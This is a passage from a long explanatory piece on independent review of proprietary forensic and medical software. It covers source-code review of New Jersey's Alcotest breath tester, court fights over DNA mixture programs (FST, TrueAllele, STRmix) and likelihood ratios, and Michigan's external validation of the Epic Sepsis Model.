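One of those criticisms was mistaken. During a breath the device takes an infrared reading every quarter of a second. It averages the first two, then averages the result with the third reading, and so on. Base One correctly noticed that this isn't an ordinary average, but according to the defence summary it concluded that the first reading would count most. In fact, the last reading counts most. With four readings, the first two have a weight of one eighth each, the third a quarter and the last a half. If the readings are 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.08, an ordinary average gives 0.065 and the device's method gives 0.0725.

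The higher figure is worse for the driver, but it may well be more accurate. The last part of a breath comes from deepest in the lungs, where the air best reflects the alcohol in the blood, and the court approved the method for that reason. A programmer can establish that the code favours late readings, but judging whether it should requires knowledge of how the lungs work.

Both firms also missed that the program sometimes adjusts the fuel-cell reading, which Brian Shaffer, the Draeger employee responsible for the code, revealed near the end of his testimony. Fuel cells react more slowly as they age, so the device stops measuring before the reaction is over and the reading comes out too low. When the test with the known solution shows this drift, the program raises the driver's fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. A fuel-cell reading of 0.079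 beside an infrared reading of 0.085 could rise to 0.0805, which is over the legal limit.

The court accepted the correction as scientifically sound, since it only partly makes up for a known underestimate. But Draeger had wrongly advertised the two measurements as completely independent. Two firms had the entire program, and neither recognised a routine that could affect a verdict. This did not worry the justices, partly because the device had identified known solutions correctly. They had ordered the code reading because black-box tests were not enough, but then relied on black-box tests to make up for its limits.

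### The third breath

The only coding defect that could produce a wrong result involved the third breath. Draeger's expert, Bruce Geller, found it, so the company's side probably did not look only for malicious code. The programmer had reserved memory for four readings, but three breaths produce six. The extra data overran the reserved space, an error called a buffer overflow, and corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was the lowest, the device reported the next lowest instead.

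Suppose a driver's three breaths give these readings:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| Second | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.083 | 0.082 |

The first breath reading is too far from the others, so the result should come from the second and third. Their lowest reading is 0.079, which the device should report as 0.07, below the limit. With the defect, it uses 0.081 and reports 0.08, which is enough to convict the driver.

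Ordinary tests with known solutions would be unlikely to expose this defect. When a working machine measures the same solution repeatedly, its readings agree, so it doesn't run the instructions for a third breath. A tester who thought to supply samples of different strengths could have exposed the defect.

The error was easy to fix because the printout listed all six readings correctly and only the final figure was wrong. Shaffer, who admitted introducing the error, supplied a formula for recalculating the result. The court corrected the formula and attached it to its order as a worksheet.

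### A wrong rule, correctly programmed

The formula needed correcting because it used the wrong tolerance, the maximum distance from the mean at which the device accepts a reading. New Jersey had long required breath results to lie within 0.01 percentage points of each other. In 2003 a trial judge mistakenly described the Alcotest's tolerance as twice its actual size. Thomas Brettell, who directed the state's forensic laboratory, knew the judge's mathematics was wrong. The state still had Draeger reprogram the device to use the wider tolerance, partly because critics had complained about how often it required a third breath.

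In one of the court's examples, a driver's readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, with a mean of 0.086. The proper tolerance runs from 0.081 to 0.091, so the reading of 0.080 is too low and the driver should blow again. The doubled tolerance runs from 0.076 to 0.096, so all four readings are accepted and the device reports 0.08.

This was what the state had asked for, not a bug, so the program would have passed verification. Brettell's testimony and a comparison of results from two places with different firmware versions revealed the problem in the first round of hearings, before the defendants' experts had seen the source code. Third breaths had almost disappeared where the police used the wider tolerance, though the court estimated that as many as 5% of drivers would otherwise have needed one. The lack of third breaths also hid the buffer overflow, which could do harm only when there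 was a third breath.

### The court's conditions

In March 2008 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the Alcotest was reliable enough for its results to be used as evidence, on several conditions. The state had to recalculate the result in every pending case with the proper tolerance. If two breaths didn't agree under that rule, prosecutors could not use the printout to prove that the driver was over the limit. The state also had to correct for the overflow in tests with three breaths.

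New firmware had to fix both problems and re-enable a feature that shuts the device down after a catastrophic error. Draeger had disabled it, but there was no credible evidence that this had ever produced a false reading. The firmware also had to print its version number on every report, which lets a defendant check whether the police station's machine ran the version the experts had read. Only Draeger would be able to alter the program, and the state had to give the public specific notice of any changes. The police had to recalibrate every machine twice a year instead of once. The court refused to impose a programming standard or appoint a permanent independent reviewer.

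Outsiders found it no easier to examine the device afterwards. In the summer of 2008 Nicholas Snow, a chemist at Seton Hall University, tried to buy one for his laboratory. Draeger told him that its policy was not to supply instruments to the general public, and that state approval would make no difference. Denbeaux, Kahl and colleagues write in *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* that the state's contract with Draeger also prohibited the state from reverse engineering the machines. Meanwhile, according to one of Schneier's readers, Draeger's website advertised the Alcotest as the only breath tester with source code reviewed by independent third parties and approved by a supreme court.

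### The skipped thermometer

A correct program still gives wrong answers if someone sets up the machine badly. To calibrate an Alcotest, a police coordinator heats solutions of known strength to 34°C and has the machine measure the vapour. A solution that is too cool gives off less alcohol. The machine is then calibrated as if this weaker vapour were full strength, so its later readings for drivers are too high. Experts in Chun thought that a difference of one degree might change the alcohol in a breath by about 6%. If no later check caught it, a calibration error of that size would turn a true 0.076 into about 0.081.

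New Jersey's procedure therefore required the coordinator to check the temperature with a separate thermometer whose accuracy was traceable to national standards. In 2016 prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, a coordinator who calibrated machines in five counties, with skipping this check and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. Machines he had calibrated had tested 20,667 people.

In *New Jersey v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that the thermometer was redundant because the Alcotest had so many other safeguards. Draeger had made and calibrated the other two temperature probes, so the thermometer was the only independent check. The special master found that three fairly minor errors together could leave a machine miscalibrated without anyone noticing. The court ruled that results from machines calibrated without the thermometer were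 inadmissible. It also vacated the conviction of Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty because of her Alcotest result and had since died.

Neither Base One nor SysTest could have found this by reading code, because the alleged fault lay in what a coordinator did years later. The Chun court had tried to guard against such risks by requiring the state to give defendants the calibration records. But those records were reliable only if the coordinator filled them in truthfully, and the court in Cassidy recommended that coordinators write down each thermometer reading. In 2022 the New Jersey Supreme Court had to send another case to a judge to establish which counties Dennis's conduct had affected and what the state had told the defendants.

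### The successor device

When Draeger discontinued the 7110, the state began replacing it with the Alcotest 9510 and asked for a single ruling on the new model's reliability. In *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham*, an order of 1 May 2023, the New Jersey Supreme Court appointed a judge to hold hearings and paused prosecutions that rested on the 9510 alone. In Massachusetts, where 531 defendants had challenged the same model, the District Court had limited the source-code hearing in *Commonwealth v. Ananias* to static analysis, which means examining a program without running it.

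The New Jersey case stalled over who would pay for experts. Cunningham argued that she should not have to, since the state wanted the ruling and it would affect drivers everywhere. The court had made the state pay in Cassidy, but that defendant was indigent and Cunningham was not. The justices twice refused to make the state pay for her experts, though they made it pay for transcripts. She eventually withdrew her challenge, and none of the eight other defendants the state had originally named asked to take her place.

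The New Jersey Supreme Court dismissed the appeal on 19 December 2025 and let the prosecutions resume without deciding whether the 9510 is reliable (*Notice and Order*, 2025). Individual defendants may still challenge the device.

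## Forensic DNA software: reading the code against testing the program

An expert who doubts a breath-testing device can give it vapour of known alcohol concentration and check whether it reports that concentration. Crime laboratories use programs to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA, but nobody knows the correct value of the number these programs produce. Experts can still test such a program on mixtures made from known people's DNA, or read its source code, which the owner often keeps as a trade secret. American courts disagree about whether a defendant who can test the program is also entitled to read its source code.

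### Mixed samples

Forensic laboratories examine only a small set of places on the chromosomes, called loci, where a short sequence of DNA repeats. The number of repeats varies between people. Laboratories label each variant, or allele, by its number of repeats. Everybody inherits one allele at each locus from each parent, so one person may have a 6 and an 8 at a locus, and another person may have two 9s.

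A clean sample from one person shows at most two alleles at a locus. If a swab from a gun shows three, such as a 6, an 8 and an 11, at least two people probably left DNA on it, and possibly more. People often share alleles, so counting them can mislead. *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Lerer, 2025), a public defender's brief in a New Jersey murder case, gives an example of a four-person mixture that most analysts would mistake for a two-person one.

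Small amounts of DNA make the problem worse. An allele may fail to show up (drop-out), or a stray fragment may add an allele that belongs to nobody involved (drop-in). Copying the DNA also produces small false signals beside the real ones. Analysts often cannot interpret such a sample themselves. With a probabilistic genotyping program, an analyst enters the number of people assumed to have contributed DNA, and the program calculates how well different combinations of profiles would explain the data.

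### The likelihood ratio

These programs report a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here E is the DNA data, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the defendant contributed to the sample, and Hd is the hypothesis that an unrelated person contributed instead. A ratio above 1 supports Hp, and a ratio below 1 supports Hd.

Suppose a sample from one person shows a 6 and an 8 at one locus. If the defendant has a 6 and an 8, and he left the sample, this result is almost certain, so the top of the fraction is about 1. If 10% of the alleles in the population are 6s and 20% are 8s, an unrelated person has this pair with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. The ratio is 1/0.04 = 25. If the defendant instead has a 6 and an 11, he could have left the sample only if his 11 dropped out and a stray 8 dropped in. If the chance of that is 0.004, the ratio is 0.004/0.04 = 0.1, which is evidence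 that he didn't leave it.

The program multiplies the ratios for all the loci, assuming that a person's alleles at one locus do not help predict those at another. Modest ratios can therefore produce an enormous combined ratio, such as about 11 trillion for 15 loci with a ratio of 7.4 each.

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 multiplies the odds that the defendant contributed DNA by 1,000, which is different from making them 1,000 to 1. If he was one of 10,001 people equally likely to have touched the gun, the odds were 1 to 10,000 before the DNA test and 1 to 10 after it.

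Because the program multiplies, leaving out one locus can reverse the result:

| Loci used | Calculation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 × 3 × 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A and B only | 2 × 3 | 6 |

The evidence from all three loci slightly favours the view that somebody else contributed, but without locus C it favours the view that the defendant did. New York City's laboratory would describe a ratio of 6 as "limited support" for the prosecution's hypothesis. It used "moderate" for ratios from 10 to 100, "strong" from 100 to 1,000 and "very strong" above that.

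### New York's undisclosed function

The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2010, and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. For more than five years the office refused to let defence experts examine the source code, the development documents or a working copy, even under a protective order. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account. Its co-authors include staff of two public-defender organisations and Nathaniel Adams, an engineer who had examined the code for the defence.

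A state commission approved FST based on the office's own validation study, which used 439 mixtures of two or three people's DNA. The program went into service in April 2011. The office took it offline almost immediately and brought it back in June with changes it did not report to the commission.

In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to give the code to one defendant's experts under a protective order. The experts found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which the office had not described in sworn testimony or in its published articles. For each locus, the function adds up the population frequencies of the alleles in the sample. If the total reaches 97% in any one of four populations (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic), FST removes that locus from the calculation without alerting the analyst.

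The function seems to have been a workaround. Allele frequencies at a locus should never add up to more than 100%, but in FST they sometimes did, perhaps because of contamination or because the program assigned rare alleles a minimum frequency. The office could have corrected the totals, but instead it discarded the loci where the problem might arise.

At a locus that reaches the threshold, the sample contains nearly all the common alleles. A random person's two alleles would both be among them about 94% of the time (0.97²), so finding the defendant's there is only weak evidence that he contributed. If one of his alleles is missing, that may be good evidence that he did not. The function discards the locus in either case.

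ProPublica and a Yale law clinic then persuaded the judge to unseal the code and the experts' findings. In a 2017 affidavit, an assistant director of the office said it had not needed to report the change because the change "did not affect the methodology of the program".

Matthews and colleagues tested that claim by running the office's 439 mixtures through FST with and without the function. The function removed at least one locus in 104 of them, or 23.7%. In 1,245 comparisons between the mixtures and their true contributors, the verbal description of the result changed in 36. Three true contributors went from a ratio above 1 to one below it, and one went the other way. These changes were small compared with FST's general tendency to miss people, since about a fifth of true contributors had a ratio below 1 with or without the function.

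To see how the function might affect innocent people, the researchers took 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed to it. The function raised the ratio above 1 in five of these 28,000 comparisons, which involved four people. It lowered the ratio below 1 in about as many, and the detailed results show 23 false inclusions both with and without the function. However, nine of the 23 counted as moderate support or stronger with the function, compared with five without it.

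The researchers call the number of affected samples modest and found no sign that the office had meant to disadvantage defendants. They showed that the function changed some of FST's results, but not that it led FST to implicate more innocent people. A defendant had no way of finding out whether the function had changed the result in his case.

John Buckleton, who helped create the rival program STRmix, and James Curran replied in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (2020). They agree that the function ignores a locus above the 0.97 threshold, which they call "locus dropping", and that one population is enough to trigger it. They also group FST with LRmix and Lab Retriever as simpler, "semi-continuous" programs, which consider the alleles present but make little or no use of the strength of each signal. On their account, locus dropping is a documented rule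 of a relatively simple program, though the office did not document it for the commission or the defendants while it was using the program.

The episode supports both methods of review. Reading the code revealed the added function, and only running the program showed how much it mattered. In principle, testers could have found the change without reading the code, by running the same mixtures through the April and June versions and comparing the results, but the office had also refused to hand over working copies. The validation study could not have revealed the function either, because the office added it after the study.

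### TrueAllele in the Third Circuit

TrueAllele is a commercial program made by Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania admitted its results without making the company disclose the source code. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that ruling in March 2026, in an opinion by Judge Bove, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*.

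Police had found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identity card. The state laboratory found several people's DNA on the gun and could not say whether Anderson's was among them. Cybergenetics ran the laboratory's data through TrueAllele and reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson pleaded guilty to possessing the gun unlawfully but kept the right to appeal against the use of the DNA evidence.

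Federal courts decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it, partly by considering whether it can be tested. The Third Circuit thought the defence had ample opportunity to test TrueAllele. Prosecutors had offered the defence a computer running the program, the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory. The defence also had the algorithm, the mathematical method the code carries out, and a log of changes to the code. The court called the code itself "just a compilation of words and programmer syntax" that implements the algorithm.

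That description does not address the problem FST illustrates, that a program may not follow its published method. The court also suggested that the defence could have compared the change log with the open code of other DNA programs. The comparison might reveal differences in approach, but it would not show whether Cybergenetics' programmers had made a mistake.

The evidence from testing was more substantial. The government presented 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed. Its expert, Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, had co-written seven of those eight. The court left his co-authorship as a matter for cross-examination and stressed that the peer reviewers were anonymous and independent. But peer reviewers normally judge a manuscript without repeating the tests, so their independence doesn't make the tests independent.

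Cybergenetics had also run the data from Anderson's gun through five unaffiliated programs, and all gave ratios similar to TrueAllele's. Their agreement is better evidence about Anderson's own case than any validation study, because a programming mistake in TrueAllele would be unlikely to appear in five programs that other people wrote. It is weaker evidence against problems that could affect all six, such as a contaminated swab or a wrong assumption about the number of contributors, and it comes from the company that was defending the result.

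The defence offered little that was specific to TrueAllele. One of its experts cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which would mean about a thousand errors in a program of TrueAllele's size. He could not say that any such error affected a likelihood ratio, although he had examined part of the code under a protective order in an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*. The court treated the average as speculation.

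Anderson's experts also objected that computer scientists and software engineers had not accepted TrueAllele. The court replied that the relevant field was forensic DNA identification. It reasoned that nearly every science now uses software, so a rule requiring programmers to approve each science's methods would have no obvious limit. Its test for acceptance therefore left out the profession best placed to judge whether the code matches the algorithm.

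### The error rate of one in 146 trillion

The court considered TrueAllele's error rate very low and relied on two figures from Perlin, the program's developer. One was a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, which Perlin had helped to measure. It came from *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014), a study by people from Cybergenetics and Virginia's state forensic laboratory.

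The researchers used 92 mixtures from 72 criminal cases and made 111 comparisons with the profiles of people relevant to each case. These comparisons alone could not support a rate of 0.005%. By the 3/n rule, 111 tests without an error give an upper bound of 2.7%, and a bound of 0.005% requires 60,000 tests. The figure presumably rests on comparing the mixtures with thousands of unrelated people's profiles, which a computer can do quickly. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often a stranger matches by chance. But all these comparisons use the same 92 mixtures, so they could miss a fault that appears only in other kinds of sample. Comparisons with strangers are also of little use for estimating the risk to a contributor's brother, who shares many of the contributor's alleles.

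Perlin's second figure was an error rate of about one in 146 trillion for a match as strong as Anderson's. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* quotes clearer wording from the company's report: "only 1 in 146 trillion people would match as strongly". The figure is the program's calculation of how rare such a profile should be. Nobody could have obtained it by counting errors, because supporting it that way would take about 438 trillion error-free tests, more than 50,000 for every person alive.

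The reasoning behind such figures is sound as far as it goes. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the average probability of the data if an unrelated person had contributed, weighted by how common each possible profile is. If someone has a ratio of 1,000, the data are 1,000 times as probable with that person as the contributor as they are on average. At most one unrelated person in 1,000 can have a ratio that high, for the same reason that at most one person in ten can earn ten times the average income. In general, at most one unrelated person in x can have a ratio of x or more. Perlin's figure is well within the limit of one in 11.5 trillion for a ratio of 11.5 trillion.

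The limit holds only if the program has calculated the ratio correctly from correct assumptions. If a programming mistake made every ratio a thousand times too high, the stated error rate would fall even though the real risk of error had risen. Anderson argued that the error rates left out faults in the code and mistakes by the people running it. The court answered that tests would let the defence find such errors, but Anderson's objection was right about the second figure.

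The figure also leaves out laboratory error. If staff mix up or contaminate even one sample in 100,000, that risk is more than a billion times larger than one in 146 trillion. Jurors who hear "one in 146 trillion" may well think it is the chance that the whole result is wrong. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) has a section on whether a match probability smaller than the rate of false positives is irrelevant or prejudicial.

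### State v. Pickett

Five years before the Third Circuit's ruling, a New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion about the same program. Prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask that police found along his escape route. The trial judge refused his request for the source code. In February 2021 the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*.

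At the time, New Jersey required a scientific method to be generally accepted in its field before a jury could hear about it. The Appellate Division held that TrueAllele belonged to both computer science and forensic genetics, and that acceptance by geneticists might not be enough. It relied on a 2016 report in which the president's science advisers said independent scientists should establish both that such methods are valid and that the software carries them out correctly. None of TrueAllele's 36 validation studies at that point had examined the code. Perlin had written six of the seven published in peer-reviewed journals and was credited with guidance in the seventh.

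Prosecutors pointed out that eighteen courts had refused to order an independent review of the code. The Appellate Division replied that the later rulings had relied on the first, which had accepted Perlin's view that validation studies were the best test. It called the result a "house of cards". It also cited its own state's breath-test case, *State v. Chun*, in which experts had read the code and found errors.

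Another reason was specific to DNA software. A laboratory can check a breath reading against a blood test, but it has no known true likelihood ratio to check the software's result against, because the ratio depends on the model's assumptions. The court thought reading the code was the nearest substitute for that check.

The ruling does not give every defendant the code. A defendant must show a particular need for it, and the judge considers four things:

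1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from experts;
2. how specific the request is;
3. what could protect the company's intellectual property, such as a protective order;
4. anything else particular to the case.

The court found that Pickett had met this test and was entitled to the code, the records of testing and known bugs, and the design documents.

Part of the court's case for reading code was weaker than it appeared. The court wrote that independent analysts who reviewed STRmix's code uncovered false results in sixty cases, but later acknowledged that testing had found STRmix's errors first. STRmix (2021) published a correction within two weeks, objecting that several outside briefs in the case had misdescribed its program. The FST example was sounder, although the court called that program simply "unreliable", which goes further than the measurements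 by Matthews and colleagues support.

### Pen and paper

By the time of the appeal, prosecutors were no longer refusing all access to TrueAllele's code. They and Pickett's lawyers disagreed about the terms.

Cybergenetics had first offered to let one defence expert read the code at a time and place of the company's choosing, under supervision and on video. The expert could not bring in a phone or storage device, could take notes only by hand, and would have to surrender them afterwards. Any breach would trigger an automatic $1 million payment. The company later let experts keep their notes, and prosecutors offered a room in their own office, but notes still had to be handwritten and the $1 million liability remained, even for a negligent leak. Prosecutors also wanted the defence to carry $3 million of insurance.

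Adams, who was also Pickett's expert, said that no expert would accept such liability. He also objected that he could not compile or run the program, or email colleagues in biology or statistics about what he saw. The email restriction would have prevented an interdisciplinary review of a program that combines those two fields with computer science.

Perlin argued that reading the code was unreasonable in any case. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical text, and he estimated that a person could read ten lines an hour, so reading it all would take 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half years of full-time work. The Appellate Division concluded from this estimate that an offer to let somebody read the code by eye was not meaningful access. Reviewers normally search the code, run parts of it and concentrate on the routines that affect the result, all of which require a working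 copy on a computer.

Companies accept looser terms for source code review when they sue each other. The federal court for northern California, which hears many of the largest patent cases, has a model protective order that lets reviewers print parts of the source code and has no clause on financial liability. The Appellate Division noted that it had been shown no source code order as strict as the one Cybergenetics wanted. It left the details to the trial judge but indicated that Pickett's proposal was reasonable. That proposal would let experts copy extracts for their reports, bar people with an interest in competing software from the review, and impose civil and criminal penalties on anyone who wilfully broke the order.

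The trial judge issued a protective order on 1 March 2021, and a further request for leave to appeal followed three weeks later. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Source Code*, a list of rulings that runs to February 2026, includes nothing later in Pickett's case and no finding from a review of the code. Of the two dozen cases on the list, only Pickett's and one in Virginia led to a protective order. *Pickett* established a right to read TrueAllele's code, but it is unclear whether anyone has used that right.

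### Two readings of STRmix

STRmix had a much fuller hearing in New Jersey, with twelve days of testimony and argument. Two public bodies, in New Zealand and South Australia, developed the program, and at least 120 American laboratories use it. Prosecutors wanted to use its results against Paul Caneiro, whom they had charged with four murders. In March 2025, Judge Lemieux (2025) ruled in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* that the program was reliable and the jury could hear the results. By then New Jersey used a test of reliability similar to the federal one.

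Two defence experts had seen the source code. Adams spent three days with the older of the two versions at issue but never got a working copy to run, partly because he lacked a licence file. The judge gave his opinions minimal weight and criticised him for not asking the developers for more help. Paul Martin, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, looked at both versions. He thought the code was professional and well written, but "surfed across" most of it and did not look for bugs, which the defence had not hired him to do. He noticed that the older version lacked a safeguard against numbers too large for the memory reserved for them. Neither expert identified an error that had affected a result.

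Adams had read STRmix's code in earlier cases too, and hinted that he had seen serious flaws, but said protective orders and the threat of lawsuits prevented him from describing them. The judge found it hard to credit flaws that Adams could neither name nor reproduce. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly about the expert who had seen TrueAllele's code in *Ellis*, and observed that Anderson's lawyers had not asked for relief from the protective order in *Ellis*. Such orders make it hard for one defendant to use another's review, so the next defendant has to pay for a new one. Courts can also wrongly infer that an expert found no flaws when an order prevents the expert from describing them.

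Lemieux relied mainly on tests with known samples. One study combined data from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people. Buckleton testified that testers had compared STRmix's results with non-contributors' profiles nine billion times. There was evidence that the program gave a true contributor a ratio below 1 less than 7% of the time, and a non-contributor a ratio above 1 between 1% and 2% of the time. Most of these false inclusions presumably had low ratios. The judge also noted that known-sample testing had found every coding error discovered in STRmix so far, and that reading the code had found none.

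Caneiro's lawyers replied that neither kind of check could replace independent verification and validation, which NASA requires for human spaceflight. Lerer's brief gives several reasons why known samples are not enough:

- They may never run much of the code. Martin found that one version had no tests of individual components and the other had too few.
- Software does not fail gradually. A crane that can lift 100 pounds can also lift 10, but a boatyard's booking program may work for a thousand customers and fail on the first with a very long name.
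- Testers usually check only whether the ratio is above or below 1. If a true contributor gets 50,000, nobody can tell whether the program should have produced 10,000.
- A person can't check the calculation by hand, because STRmix may perform billions of steps for a single sample.
- The developers and the laboratories that wanted to use the program ran most of the tests.

The brief also denies that defence experts can fill the gap by reading the code for a few days. Verification and validation can take up half the cost of building a program, which no public defender can afford. The brief adds that users found all thirteen coding errors that STRmix's developers have published. The judge took the discovery of errors through use as evidence that testing works, while the defence took it to mean that errors had reached laboratories before anyone caught them.

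The judge rejected the demand for independent verification largely because no rule requires it. The standard the defence wanted, IEEE 1012, is voluntary, although IEEE has said that DNA software should be considered reliable only after such verification. He also declined to treat STRmix as safety-critical. When brakes or a reactor fail, the harm is immediate, but a jury hears cross-examination before it acts on a DNA result. Cross-examination is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, however, because lawyers and jurors can't recalculate the ratio either.

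His view that verification "has nothing to do with the reliable functionality of a program" is also too strong. FST's office validated one program and used another, and checking the second against its published method would have revealed the difference. Validation can show that a program usually works, but a defendant also needs to know that the laboratory used the validated program.

Testing can do more than the defence acknowledged. It can check the size of the ratios as well as their direction, because at most one non-contributor in x should have a ratio of x or more. In nine billion comparisons with non-contributors, no more than about nine should produce a ratio of a billion or more. If hundreds did, the program would be overstating the strength of the evidence. In an earlier federal case, *United States v. Lewis*, a court-appointed expert reviewed the published studies of STRmix, and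 the court found its ratios properly calibrated. But this check works only for ratios up to a few billion, and in Caneiro's case one stain on a pair of jeans produced a ratio of 470 sextillion, or 47 followed by 22 zeros.

The state police had also analysed stains on those jeans by traditional methods and reached a conclusion consistent with STRmix's. The judge thought it hard to imagine a better demonstration of reliability. This comparison is a good check when there is enough DNA for traditional analysis, but laboratories need these programs most for samples with too little.

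Neither the code nor the validation studies can show whether the analyst gave the program the right assumptions about a particular sample. In *United States v. Ortiz*, a 2024 California case described by Criminal Legal News, an analyst told STRmix to assume five contributors. The program had not been validated for six or more. Dan Krane, a biologist who testified for the defence and a co-author of the FST study, showed good reason to think there were at least six. The judge excluded the result.

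## A hospital sepsis alarm: outside validation of a commercial model

Laboratories can test DNA software on mixtures they prepare themselves, but a hospital alarm has to be tested on real patients, using the records a hospital builds up of what the alarm predicted and what then happened. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan used such records to test the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. They could compare its predictions with the outcomes without the source code or an explanation of any score.

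### From a score to an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives, but doctors often recognise sepsis late because it looks different from patient to patient.

Epic Systems makes software for electronic medical records. Its sepsis model reads each patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes and scores the patient's risk of developing sepsis from 0 to 100. The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Epic trained it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three healthcare organisations. A formula like this is fairly easy to read, so the first version was opaque mainly because it was proprietary.

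Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), and a committee at Michigan's hospital chose 6. If a patient there scores 3, then 5, then 7, the 7 triggers the alert. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms, and doctors and nurses who see too many false alarms may start to ignore all alerts.

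### Adoption before outside tests

Many hospitals already had Epic's software when the sepsis model appeared. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts Epic's share at 56% of US hospitals and health systems. Treatment guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) says this advice led to broad adoption of automated tools, and that health systems commonly install them without testing them on their own patients.

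Regulators had not tested the model either. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024) describes the first AI sepsis tool the FDA authorised for commercial use, which was a different product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. Under Price's scheme, the model would have been tested on independent data before any use on patients, but hospitals relied instead on what Epic told them.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the test at Michigan began after the university's health system asked Karandeep Singh to chair a committee overseeing its use of machine learning. Singh noticed how little vendors disclosed about their tools. His hospital had licensed Epic's model, which the company described as highly accurate, but no one had independently validated it.

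The hospital's database already held the model's scores, and its medical records showed who developed sepsis and when, so the Michigan researchers could audit the model without Epic arranging access. Testers of the breath device and New York's DNA program, by contrast, had depended on the owners' cooperation. The researchers had less than black-box access in that they worked with the scores of past patients instead of submitting inputs of their own choosing. But they also had the outcomes, which black-box access doesn't provide. Only customers and people they let in can do this kind of audit. A patient whose sepsis the alarm missed can't, because one medical record is far too little to measure an error rate.

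### The 2021 test

Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At a threshold of 6 the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
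|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of about 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were right, a positive predictive value of about 12%. The model was better than chance, because alerts placed at random on the same number of hospitalisations would have caught about 463 cases. But a patient without an alert still had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for all patients, so the absence of an alert was hardly reassuring.

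Many of the 843 correct alerts could not have sped up treatment, because doctors were already giving those patients antibiotics promptly. Only 183 were for patients who did not receive antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 patients to find one whose treatment the model might have sped up.

These figures depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve, or AUC, summarises how well a model ranks patients across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients wrongly flagged as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and four without it score 2, 3, 5 and 7. Pairing each patient with sepsis with each patient without it gives eight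 pairs. The patient with 9 outranks all four patients without sepsis and the patient with 4 outranks two, so the AUC is 6/8, or 0.75. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing averages 0.5.

Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan. The company's own figures were between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score about 63% of the time, while Epic's figures implied at least 76%. Several later tests of the same version also found that it separated the two groups poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported this result in two county emergency departments.

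### Epic's reply

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objection that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. But the threshold they chose, 6, was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, though the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The objection also does not apply to the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

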